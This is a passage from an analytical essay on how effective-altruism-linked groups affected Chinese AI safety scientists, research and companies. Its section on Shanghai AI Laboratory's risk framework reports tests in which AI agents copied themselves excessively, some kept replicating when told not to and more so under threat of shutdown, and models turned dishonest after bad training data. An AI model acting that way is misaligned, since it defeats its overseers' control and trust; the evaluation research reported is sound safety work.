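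Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio's warnings were another possible source of concern, at least partly separate from the organizations. In October 2023 Yao and Xue joined them in writing *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which warned that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction and called on large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The IDAIS statement from Beijing five months later repeated this demand, which Yao and Xue, who both took part in the dialogue, had already published. Chinese scientists had professional reasons to listen to Hinton and Bengio, whose work underlies modern AI. But Hinton and Bengio had also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, and Bengio helped convene IDAIS.

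Zeng became the most outspoken of the group that year. In *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023), he proposed a Global AI Safety Committee that would include every country. He then told the UN Security Council, as quoted by MIRI, that "the risk of AI replacing and causing the extinction of humankind" was present in both the short and the long term. He has kept to this view, and state media have published it. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (2026), he explained to a People's Daily commentator why safety should come first.

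### Bletchley and the International AI Safety Report

Britain's decision to invite China to the November 2023 Bletchley summit was controversial. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology who had been an AI researcher, and signed the declaration on risks from frontier AI.

Gao and the six signatories had all spoken or written about the danger by then, so the summit can't have given them the idea. It could have made the subject easier to raise with officials. This matters because, as Sheehan explains, Chinese academics sit on the government's advisory bodies and usually have more say in AI policy than company executives do. He is cautious about what China's signature meant, since the declaration required nothing of China and Chinese officials feared being excluded from international rule-making.

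A few weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that included the same demand for human control as the 2021 norms. So at least that phrase had reached China's top leadership through domestic channels.

Concordia AI was one of several non-governmental Chinese institutions at the summit, according to its *AI Safety in China #4*. Tse handed out Concordia AI's report on China there. Britain set the agenda and sent the invitations, but one of the people explaining China to the other guests came from an organization linked to effective altruism.

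The *International AI Safety Report*, which Britain commissioned at the time and Bengio leads, has a similar mixture. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang served as senior advisers, Zeng sat on the expert panel, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. All three scientists had publicly expressed concern before they took these posts, so the report didn't cause their concern, though it did give them an official role abroad. To isolate effective altruism's influence, one would have to know who would have written Ng's passages without Concordia AI and whether Chinese scientists would still have taken part, which they probably would have, given who was asking.

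One channel is older than all of these and seems to have had no connection with effective altruism. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) describes three unofficial dialogues that Tsinghua ran with the Brookings Institution and two other Western organizations between October 2019 and October 2020. The dialogues were about military AI, not AI escaping human control. But Fu Ying was already discussing AI dangers with foreigners four years before IDAIS existed, and she later signed IDAIS statements. One of the Western organizations, the Berggruen Institute, later co-hosted the Venice meeting.

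### Which came first, person by person

The table counts the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute as linked organizations, although their ties to effective altruism have not been checked. Including them moves the date of some contacts earlier, which is less favorable to the idea that the scientists' concern came first.

| Person | Earliest dated concern | First documented contact | Which came first |
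|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Public talks, from about 2020 | BAAI safety forum, June 2023 | Concern, on thin evidence |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Extinction statement, May 2023 | The same signature | Unknown |
| Xue Lan | Ethical norms, September 2021 | IDAIS in Beijing, March 2024 | Concern, if the norms reflect his own view |
| Zeng Yi | Extinction statement, May 2023; knew the arguments by 2020 | The same signature | Unknown |
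| HongJiang Zhang | Dialogue with Russell, 2021 | IDAIS near Oxford, October 2023; BAAI worked with Tse from about 2019 | Unknown |
| Huang Tiejun | AGI paper, 2021 | Pause letter, spring 2023; BAAI worked with Tse from about 2019 | Probably concern |
| Gao Wen | AGI paper, 2021 | None recorded | Concern without contact |

Nobody in the table clearly became concerned because of contact with the organizations. Ya-Qin Zhang comes closest, because his earliest dated expression of concern is his signature on the Center for AI Safety's statement on human extinction. People rarely sign such a statement when they first hear of the subject, so he had presumably thought about it before, perhaps only since ChatGPT. If the Center for AI Safety doesn't count as a linked organization, he and Zeng both move to the "concern first" group.

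A speech by Zeng from 2018 or 2019 might show whether he was concerned before the organizations reached him. For HongJiang Zhang, the missing evidence is what Tse discussed at BAAI, which may never have been written down.

Some of the concern may also be for show. Logogram calls it plausible that some Chinese experts talk about AI safety to join a global class of farsighted visionaries, and more likely when their interest is recent and shallow. But most of the remarks it collects were in Chinese, often in speeches to Chinese audiences, which makes it less likely that they were meant to impress foreigners.

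### How far selection explains the signatures

All six signatories had a public record on AI risk before they first signed an IDAIS statement. The gap was about five months for Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng, and between two and about three years for Yao, Huang, Xue and HongJiang Zhang. These particular names therefore appear on the statements mostly because of the selection of people who already had such a record.

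It may explain less about the other signatories. These six are about a quarter of the 25 people based in China who signed at the first four meetings, and they are the most famous, so their old speeches are the easiest to find. A younger researcher who signed in Shanghai in 2025 could have first learned about the subject through Concordia's lectures or fellowship.

Selection also doesn't explain why some people became more worried over time. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". A year later he warned that intelligent enough models would deceive people. Gao, at the 2024 conference, still described AGI as a distant possibility. Both men had raised the subject by about 2021, but only Yao had since spent time with Russell, Bengio and the IDAIS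 organizers.

That contrast is about the best evidence that contact strengthened an existing concern, but it is weak. Gao's calmer view might be why he never signed, rather than a result of staying away. Zhou Bowen, the new director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, joined Yao at that conference in calling for an urgent shift of research toward safety, a year before his first known IDAIS meeting. He says he had been thinking about AGI since 2016.

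## Whether safety research grew at the universities and state laboratories that were reached

Chinese research on frontier safety has grown several-fold since 2023. Shanghai AI Laboratory, the research group that has worked most closely with a linked organization, now contributes to about a tenth of it. But universities with no known contact also began working on frontier safety, some before the laboratory's first recorded contact, so contact with the organizations can explain only part of the growth.

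### How many papers there are, and what counts as one

Almost every figure for this research comes from Concordia AI. *The State of AI Safety in China* found nearly 15 papers a month in the six months to spring 2024, compared with 6 a month over the previous seven months. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), citing Concordia AI's July 2026 edition, gives around 36 papers for June 2025 and 57 for April 2026. The April figure is 3.8 times the 2024 average, so output roughly doubled each year.

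This compares a six-month average with single months, which can be unusual, for instance when a large conference has a deadline. Growth was also fastest at the start. Output rose 2.5-fold between mid-2023 and the following winter, but only about 1.6-fold in the ten months to April 2026. The first IDAIS meeting in Beijing took place near the end of that early surge, and all of Shanghai AI Laboratory's recorded contact came after it. The timing fits ChatGPT as a cause of the growth better than it fits the organizations, though fast growth is easy when starting from six papers a month.

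Concordia AI counts published papers and preprints (papers posted online before peer review) to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. It sorts them into alignment, robustness, "systemic safety" (cyberattacks, misuse of AI in science, fake-image detection and watermarking) and monitoring, which includes testing models for dangerous abilities and trying to explain what happens inside them.

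At least one definition changed between editions. In 2024, a "key research group" needed a senior researcher with at least three qualifying papers in the past year. Concordia AI looked for them among the last two or three names on each paper, since those authors usually guide the work. The requirement was much looser in October 2023, and the list shrank from 13 groups to 11 even though the number of papers was rising.

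The 2026 edition lists 28 key groups, up from 11. EconoTimes doesn't give the selection rules for groups or papers, so looser rules may explain part of that rise and part of the rise from 15 papers to 57. The increase from 36 papers to 57 is more reliable, because both numbers appear in the same edition.

### How much of the growth contact could explain

Contact must account for well under 42 of the 57 Chinese safety papers in April 2026. Output had risen by 42 from 15 papers a month, but much of that growth would have happened without contact, because the field was already growing quickly before most of the contact took place and AI research was booming everywhere.

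One comparison is with Chinese AI research as a whole. *The Global AI Landscape*, AI-Radar's summary of Stanford University's annual AI Index, reports that China publishes more AI papers than any other country and that it produced 41 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. Chinese research was getting stronger, but these figures don't measure how fast the total number of papers grew.

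The total would be a poor comparison because Concordia AI's count also rises when researchers switch to large models from other subjects, as many did after ChatGPT. The number of Chinese papers on large models would be a better baseline.

Growth in safety research worldwide matters for the same reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that output in the rest of the world doubled over the same two years. At that rate, China would have gone from 15 papers a month to 30, and causes particular to China would account for the other 27. If output elsewhere tripled, they would account for only 12. Those papers could also come from Chinese state funding or policy. There is no good way to choose between these figures without a worldwide count that uses Concordia AI's rule.

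Even if Shanghai AI Laboratory, where the contact was closest, owed all its safety papers to Concordia AI, most of the growth happened elsewhere. EconoTimes reports that the laboratory co-authored roughly one paper in ten, which would be about 6 of the 57 in April 2026. Without those 6, output would still have been 3.4 times the 2024 average. Universities account for 20 of the 28 key groups, and the known contact there was usually a few professors signing statements.

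### Reached and unreached groups compared

The table compares eight institutions or groups. Organizations linked to effective altruism reached five of them, and the other three are universities with no known contact. The research listed up to May 2024 comes from *The State of AI Safety in China*.

| Group | First known contact | Kind of contact | Safety research by May 2024 | Later safety research |
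|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | September 2024 | Signatures, then a joint framework | Key group since 2023; tests for misuse and harmful answers | About a tenth of papers counted; reports on deception, self-replication and other risks |
| BAAI | About 2019 | Tse's early work; co-hosted events | None among the report's examples | No separate count |
| Tsinghua University | May 2023 | Signatures by senior professors; events | Two key groups; attacks on models, alignment of AI agents | No separate count |
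| Yang Yaodong's group, Peking University | March 2024 | One signature | Key group since 2023; alignment | No separate count |
| Zeng Yi's group, Chinese Academy of Sciences | May 2023 | Repeated signatures | None among the report's examples | A test suite for frontier risks, 2026 |
| Fudan University | None known | None known | Key group since 2023; unlearning, watermarks, agents' use of tools | No separate count |
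| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | None known | None known | Two key groups; risks of AI agents in science | No separate count |
| Tianjin University | None known | None known | Tests for power-seeking and self-awareness; alignment across languages | No separate count |

Concordia AI listed both Shanghai AI Laboratory and Yang's group among the leading safety groups in October 2023, before anyone from either is known to have signed a statement or worked with a linked organization. This suggests that the organizations approached people who were already doing the research, or that those people accepted invitations because the subject interested them.

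Safety research at Tianjin University is probably the hardest to credit to the contact. The university's language-processing group built a set of tests called OpenEval, which covers "power-seeking", "self-awareness" and whether a model would cooperate with other AI systems. Linked organizations promote these same topics, but they have no known contact with the group. It may still have got the ideas from foreign papers. Fudan's researchers studied unlearning, which means removing dangerous or unwanted knowledge from a model after training, and tested whether AI agents use software tools safely.

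BAAI has had the longest contact of any group in the table. Tse worked with it from about 2019, Concordia AI co-hosted a safety forum at its conference, and its leaders helped organize the second IDAIS meeting. Yet the 2024 report credits none of its examples of notable research to BAAI. ChinaTalk points out that the academy trains models such as Emu3.5 to improve their abilities and doesn't focus mainly on safety. If close contact reliably produced safety research, BAAI should have a much larger record by now. Perhaps this was the wrong kind of contact, since it produced principles, conferences and endorsements, which BAAI's leaders could supply without changing what its engineers did.

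The contact at Tsinghua was mostly with famous people: Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan. Much of the university's relevant research came from two other teams. Concordia AI merged them into one entry in 2024 because Huang Minlie led the safety work at both. Zhang's institute did contribute a paper arguing that AI agents must respect human intentions, the conditions they work in, and limits on time and money together. The paper appeared by May 2024, after Zhang had signed his first statement, but there is no evidence that he influenced it.

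Zeng's group is a better example of research that came after contact. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) presents a test suite for frontier risks and a framework for governing them. Zeng is the last of the 21 authors. Two of the institutions listed on the paper have safety in their names, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. ("Superalignment" means keeping AI under control when it is much more intelligent than people.) This research goes well beyond the ethics slides Zeng was presenting in 2020. But he knew the foreign arguments by then, and the new institutions could have paid for such research whatever he had signed.

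Groups marked "none known" may still have had contact. If a Fudan student turned out to have joined Concordia AI's fellowship, or a Tianjin professor to have spoken at one of its forums, that group would move to the side with known contact. Ideas can also reach researchers through their employer. Microsoft Research Asia, another key group in 2024, belongs to an American company, and its researchers were trying to improve a method that Anthropic developed for training a model with a written list of principles. With the University of Science and Technology of China, they also built a test for whether AI models would help people misuse chemistry.

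Shanghai AI Laboratory's share of Chinese safety papers in early 2024 is the most useful missing number. If it was already a tenth, the laboratory has only kept pace with the field, and its later work with Concordia AI made no visible difference to how much it published. If it was a twentieth, the laboratory went from less than one paper a month to about six, and contact would be a plausible reason. Someone could calculate the share from Concordia AI's dataset, which lists individual papers.

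### The framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI

Contact may also have changed what researchers do without changing how many papers they publish. The best evidence is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Elmgren and colleagues, who work for neither organization, describe it as a detailed process for monitoring and managing the risks of frontier systems, and judge that the laboratory's accompanying tests build on the best practice worldwide.

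The framework adapts a standard approach to risk management for AI developers. They identify possible harms, set thresholds, test the model, compare the results with the thresholds, add safeguards, and assign responsibility for the decisions. A "red line" marks an outcome that nobody should accept. A "yellow line" is an early warning, a realistic way in which the model could contribute to such an outcome. Together the lines create three zones:

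- Green: developers can release the model normally but should continue to monitor it.
- Yellow: they should strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model.
- Red: they should suspend development, release or both until they have reduced the risk.

Developers place a model in a zone by considering what it can do, who might cause harm with it, and where it is running. A model that can find security flaws is more dangerous if criminals can use it and it has internet access. This approach is sensible, but it makes the zones partly a matter of judgment, since the same test score could be acceptable for one release and not for another.

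In the same month the laboratory published an evaluation report based on the framework. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models, eight from the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek and the rest from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the French company Mistral. Liu, Yu and colleagues published version 1.5 of the report in February 2026, with 13 newer models from a wider range of companies, including Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI, ByteDance, MiniMax and Tencent.

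| Risk area | Result in July 2025 | New in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line | 17 more attack scenarios |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Most models possibly yellow | Not updated |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow | Newer reasoning models more persuasive |
| Deception and scheming | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow | A little bad training data spread dishonesty |
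| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line | Agents picked up unsafe habits from experience |
| Self-replication | Mostly green in the summary, yellow in the detailed chapter | A test under threat of termination |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned | Not updated |

### Testing whether models copy themselves

In the 2025 self-replication test, researchers put an AI agent in charge of a service that was running too slowly on a small cluster of computers. The agent had ordinary permissions and a manual, and could create more copies of itself to share the work. The researchers recorded whether it checked the service, prepared to add copies, made them, and finished the task, as well as how often it made more than three copies.

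Results varied widely between developers. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72b and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves every time, but Qwen always made too many copies, while Claude never made more than three. Of the three Qwen-2.5 models tested, the smallest never copied itself, the middle one did in 40 percent of runs, and the largest always did. Shanghai AI Lab concludes that more capable models within a family replicate themselves more easily, but that safety training can keep a capable model from making too many copies.

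In a further experiment, the researchers told the agents not to use any of the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had copied itself in 90 percent of runs, then did so in 20 percent. When the researchers added that it would be shut down and replaced if it failed, the figure rose to 30 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself in both cases, while a version of Qwen3-32b continued in 90 percent of runs.

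Human engineers also normally deal with a slow service by adding copies of a program, so an agent that does this to finish its task is not necessarily trying to escape control. The excess copies and the disobedience are more worrying, but the experiment used a simulated cluster much smaller than a large company's. The models that OpenAI and Anthropic run on their own servers had to copy only the software that called them, not their own weights. The laboratory acknowledges both limitations.

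The report's summary and its detailed chapter also conflict on self-replication. The summary places most models in the green zone and says the exceptions are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The chapter says AI agents are now in the yellow zone, and one of its main examples, Qwen-2.5-72b, isn't a reasoning model. The chapter also finds that models tend to copy themselves more cautiously when they reason first. Someone who read only the summary would get the wrong idea about which models to watch.

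The report's best-known finding is that no model crossed a red line, but its self-replication tests could have placed a model only in the yellow zone, not the red. For self-replication, crossing the red line would mean widespread disruption of critical computer networks. The laboratory writes that sandboxed tests like its own can't assess this, and that a judgment would need much larger simulations and human experts.

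### What the second round added

Version 1.5 also tested remedies. Liu and colleagues trained models to resist manipulation, which cut by up to 62 percent the amount that other AI models could shift their opinions, without making the trained models less capable in general. For cybersecurity, they had one AI team attack a system while another repaired it, which helped fix more of the system's weaknesses.

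The work on deception was less encouraging. The researchers found that a model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects when only 1 to 5 percent of its training data was bad. Reducing the bad data made the model only slightly more honest. Reminding agents about safety also did little when they had picked up unsafe habits or reused dangerous tools. The researchers did not find that agents became less safe after spending time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

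The tests cover models available by the end of January 2026 and are already dated. In August 2026 *AI Safety in China* reported that risk scores on Concordia AI's own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had passed a key threshold. The laboratory and Concordia AI have since produced version 2.0 of the framework, which still uses red and yellow lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

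In November 2026, Concordia AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion for openly released models. It recommends stricter thresholds for such models because developers can't monitor or withdraw them after release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The decision is defensible, but it means that a linked organization's advice to one of China's main model developers covers only part of the danger the movement worries about most.

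### What Concordia AI contributed

Concordia AI co-wrote the 2025 framework, so it had a direct part in the risk categories, thresholds and method of placing models in zones. Its part in the testing is less clear. The evaluation reports appear under the laboratory's name, and version 1.5 lists all 21 of its authors as laboratory staff, including the director, Zhou Bowen, and Lu Chaochao, who has signed IDAIS statements. Liu and colleagues thank Concordia AI for collaborating on both the 2025 report and the framework. It seems likely that Concordia AI mainly supplied ideas about managing risk, while the laboratory supplied the researchers, computers and experiments.

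The laboratory might have done the same work alone, since it had already made a good start. By May 2024 it had published SALAD-Bench, which included more than 200 questions on misuse. It also had FLAMES, which tested for ordinary harmful answers and for agreement with Chinese values such as harmony. The evaluation reports also follow the "AI-45° Law", a 2024 principle that safety and capability should stay in balance.

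The testers could also learn from abroad without Concordia AI's help. They ran some of their tests with Inspect, free software from the British government's AI institute, and the reports cite the risk policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A team with Shanghai AI Laboratory's resources could probably have built similar tests from published material.

The laboratory's work did change in two ways after the contact, however. The questions in SALAD-Bench that Concordia AI highlighted in 2024 are mostly about people misusing AI, whereas three of the seven areas in the 2025 report (deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication) are about AI that people fail to control. The laboratory also went from scoring models to saying which results should make a developer add safeguards or stop. The EA explanation predicts this kind of change in a group that has close contact with the organization,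 on the topics the organization promotes.

This is the strongest case that contact influenced a Chinese research group, though it concerns only one laboratory. I would put more weight on it if the laboratory had shown no interest before 2024, or if another state laboratory with similar resources and no contact had continued to test only for misuse. Zhou also took over the laboratory before the framework appeared, and he says he has been interested in AGI since 2016. A new director who cares about safety could explain much of the change.

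The laboratory's work matters more because China has no new central institute to do it. Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA, unlike the British and American institutes, did not seem set up to test frontier models independently. By 2026 Shanghai AI Laboratory had a dedicated safety program and, according to ChinaTalk, released a safety platform called Shu'an. Concordia AI therefore helped write a framework for an institution that was going to be important in Chinese safety testing anyway.

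### Loss of control or agent security?

If contact caused the growth in safety research, topics like loss of control should have grown faster than topics that companies and regulators need for other reasons. There is a partial answer in the 2024 report, where alignment was the most common subject. Concordia AI also saw more attention to power-seeking and to chemical or biological misuse in tests that had earlier focused on offensive language and bias.

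But "alignment" includes work that any company with a chatbot would want. Much of it began with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce the kind of answers that people rate highly. This makes a chatbot more useful as well as safer. Research on making agents follow social norms, or on making a model behave consistently in different languages, also has obvious commercial uses. Yang's work on how a weaker system could correct a stronger one is closer to what effective altruists usually worry about, since people may one day need to correct AI systems that are stronger than they are.

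The selection rule also affects the answer. Concordia AI's early lecture series was meant to encourage alignment research, or work on telling AI what people want, because Chinese researchers already did plenty of work on resisting attacks and explaining models. The 2024 report then found a lot of alignment research and rather little on explaining frontier models. However, Concordia AI notes that much of the work on explaining models uses small ones, which its count leaves out. Part of the apparent preference for alignment therefore comes from the rule, so the preference is weaker evidence that the lectures succeeded than it seems.

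Later newsletters from Concordia AI give examples of research on loss of control. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covers Chinese papers on superalignment from early 2025, and *AI Safety in China #21* covers papers on deceptive AI from later that year. *AI Safety in China #23* describes research on whether agents copy themselves, alongside work on safer AI models for designing proteins. These examples show that Chinese scientists study loss of control, but not that its share of the total rose, because editors of a newsletter about frontier safety will choose the papers closest to its theme.

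Official demand is easier to see for agent security. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports the 2026 priorities of the working group on AI safety standards at TC260, China's standards committee. They include the safety of AI agents, safety guardrails, services that imitate people and the protection of personal data. TC260 also published a 90-page study of the risks of autonomous agents, which Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarizes. A university group that studies how to stop attackers from hijacking agents can expect officials and companies to be interested, whether or not its members worry that AI could cause human extinction.

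Zhou chairs the working group, and Wei Kai, who signed the IDAIS statement from Shanghai, is one of its vice-chairs, so two people with links to the organizations were well placed to raise loss of control. At the first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", but none of the priorities listed above is specifically about loss of control. The committee mostly chose more immediate problems, perhaps partly because the other vice-chairs came from bodies concerned with computer security, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

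State researchers have considered loss of control, but some give it little urgency. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most had inadequate safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. CAICT, the institute where Wei Kai works, also runs safety tests. ChinAI covered the first half of CAICT's 2025 report on AI safety, where the only results from these tests were on hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things confidently. All fifteen models did so more than 10 percent of the time, which is useful to know about a product but has little to do with catastrophe.

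By late 2025, papers on loss of control had also become a less reliable sign of contact. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about loss of control in TC260's revised safety framework of September 2025. A Chinese professor who starts studying the subject after that date may be influenced by TC260 as much as by Yoshua Bengio. Earlier papers are more informative, but the evidence from them is mixed. Yang's group, which had contact, worked on controlling stronger systems, but the Tianjin group tested for power-seeking without any contact that we know of.

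So the growth seems to include both kinds of research, and the general boom in large models probably explains most of it. The evidence from research topics that contact had an effect is clearest at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Saying more about the universities would require a yearly count of each group's papers on each topic.

### Concordia AI measures the field it promotes

Concordia AI counts the results of Chinese safety research, but it also wants that research to grow, helps to produce some of it and advises Chinese institutions about it, so it is partly assessing its own work. Since November 2025 it has also published quarterly reports on the safety of leading models, using its own monitoring platform.

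Its figures could be too high without any dishonesty. Somebody has to decide whether a paper is relevant to frontier safety and whether the Chinese contribution is substantial, and people who care about a field may be generous at its edges. The team may also have become better at finding papers. If it missed a third of them in 2023 but hardly any in 2026, measured growth would be 50 percent higher than real growth. (These are invented figures, and there is no evidence of an error that large.)

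However, Concordia AI has reported some things that an organization exaggerating its success would probably leave out. In 2024 it raised its standard for key groups, although this shortened the list. It also said that research on explaining frontier models was lacking. In May 2026, *AI Safety in China* reported that protection against misuse was improving on its platform but safety against loss of control was stagnating, which does not reflect well on years of work on that problem.

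Most of the other publications that give numbers repeat Concordia AI's, so a figure such as a tenth, or 50 to 60 papers a month, comes from a single count even when three publications report it. EconoTimes takes its totals from the 2026 report. ChinaTalk's figure for Shanghai AI Laboratory comes from Concordia AI's database, and so do The Cognitive Revolution's monthly counts.

The independent evidence is enough to be confident that the research exists and has grown, but not to confirm that it grew fourfold rather than, say, twofold or threefold. Carnegie's researchers noticed more Chinese technical safety work by 2023, and Elmgren and colleagues treated the Shanghai framework as a sign of progress. The papers from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zeng's group are public, so anyone can check that they concern frontier risks.

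A university library could settle much of this fairly cheaply. It could collect all preprints on large models since 2021 and have people who don't know the authors' nationality or employer decide which ones concern severe risks. It could then compare China with other countries, and the groups that were reached with those that weren't. Starting in 2021 would cover the period before ChatGPT, which Concordia AI's count leaves out.

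## Whether Chinese companies changed what they do

Chinese AI companies have made several rounds of safety promises since 2024, but they publish few test results. Their clearest changes in practice came between August and October 2026, both at companies that linked organizations had reached and at companies with no known contact with them.

### What the companies promised

The Seoul summit promises are the most demanding, because they require risk thresholds. Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories by early 2025, including Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Elmgren and colleagues found that none had kept its promises by October 2025. In December, Z.ai still had no public safety framework, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, though it had indicated it was working on a plan for existential risk.

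The framework for open models that Z.ai and Concordia AI published in November 2026 recommends a threshold to all developers, but it does not commit Z.ai to stopping at one.

The AIIA commitments of December 24, 2024 covered much more of the industry. The 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Z.ai. They agreed to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data, secure their software and hardware, allow more outside oversight, and research frontier safety, especially for AI agents and robots. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) treated the commitments as convergence and hoped that American and Chinese companies would use the upcoming Paris summit to agree on safety measures. But Concordia AI noted that the Seoul promises put more emphasis on thresholds. The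 AIIA commitments did not require companies to say which test results would stop a release.

CAICT, the state research institute that works closely with the alliance, asked the signatories to report by March 15, 2025, on their safety teams and the data they used for testing. It encouraged them to share their methods, citing OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as examples. Effective altruists did much of the safety work at those two companies, according to the EA explanation, so some of the movement's ideas may have reached Chinese developers through CAICT. Concordia AI has a seat on the alliance's safety committee and could have suggested the two examples, but anyone who followed the field would have known of them.

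At the World AI Conference in July 2025, companies repeated the commitments under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. Elmgren and colleagues noted that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. A reader disputed their account in a comment below the article, saying that the "second round" was only the alliance's plan for future work, which companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they had carried out the original commitments. If the reader is right, DeepSeek's absence means little, and there is some evidence of compliance, though only from the companies' own reports.

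In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed separate commitments on the safety of AI agents, again through the alliance. Concordia AI mentions them briefly and does not give the terms or name the companies. There is no known assessment of whether the companies have complied.

CAICT could check some of the promises because it tests models itself, but it has usually published results without naming the models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes results from July 2025 for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. CAICT rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". In February 2026 it added tests for deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these additions. Its results for AI agents that spring, summarized in ChinAI's *Around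 the Horn (26th episode)*, showed that the agents' content was mostly under control but that they often behaved harmfully in other ways. This suggests that companies had put their effort into controlling content.

### How few test results they publish

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, made the broadest check of what Chinese developers disclose. The Indian Express reported in October 2026 that the firm had reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for 31 models, or 3.6 percent. Nine models, or 1.1 percent, had a result at or before launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813.

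These percentages depend heavily on the counting method, which Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes. The researchers collected 741 product models and 116 research models, then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive conclusion about each one. A general statement that a company had trained or tested a model for safety didn't count, and a result for a main model didn't count for its other sizes and versions. A company that tested its best model thoroughly and released it in ten sizes would therefore get credit for one model in ten. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages because the companies name versions and sizes differently.

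However, the count included results on toxic language and privacy as well as dangerous abilities, so the number of models with published results on frontier safety is probably below 31. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. That finding is more informative than the 3.6 percent because it doesn't depend on how many sizes of a model a company releases. Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested Chinese models in all three areas, but the companies had not published such tests themselves.

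Companies may have run private tests, which SemiAnalysis couldn't count. DeepSeek, for example, says that it evaluates its models for safety, attacks them to find weaknesses and has internal systems for managing risk. That statement doesn't show how any particular model performed.

The study also has no comparable figure for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches, but they might also score poorly if someone counted every small variant since 2021. A better comparison may be the Future of Life Institute's safety index, although the institute campaigns on AI risk and its grades depend on reviewers' judgment. Asia Financial reported that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud all got some form of D in December 2025, while no company anywhere did better than a C. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that Z.ai, like Elon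 Musk's xAI, had begun to share more about how it assessed risks.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the five companies that had published fuller safety frameworks by July 2026 were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five are American or American-owned. The institute linked the timing to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Those deadlines may be a better explanation than any influence from effective altruists for why Meta and xAI published frameworks.

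Matt Sheehan said in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that the tests Chinese companies must run before a release take many hours of employees' time, but that the overwhelming majority of this goes into content. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that China's leading developers generally treated safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Several people the society spoke to blamed American chip restrictions for leaving less computing power for tests. A chip shortage could explain why a company runs fewer tests, but not why it doesn't publish the results it has.

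In April 2025 Alibaba published a chapter on safety in a report with a state standards institute. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* describes the methods, which included an internal platform for simulated attacks, a tool that generates attacks automatically, and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model with written principles. So Alibaba had borrowed a technique from the company that the EA explanation credits most. But it used these methods mainly to comply with Chinese rules, and the chapter didn't discuss catastrophic risks.

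### What Concordia AI found when it tested the models

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models directly, so it doesn't depend on what their developers disclose. The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers in China and elsewhere. It assessed cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks.

For each kind of risk, Concordia AI gives a model a capability score and a safety score, and combines them in a risk index. A model that can troubleshoot work with pathogens gets a high index for biology if it answers harmful questions, and a lower one if it refuses them. The scores come from existing sets of questions and tasks. One of these, StrongReject, includes 31 ways of tricking a model into giving a harmful answer.

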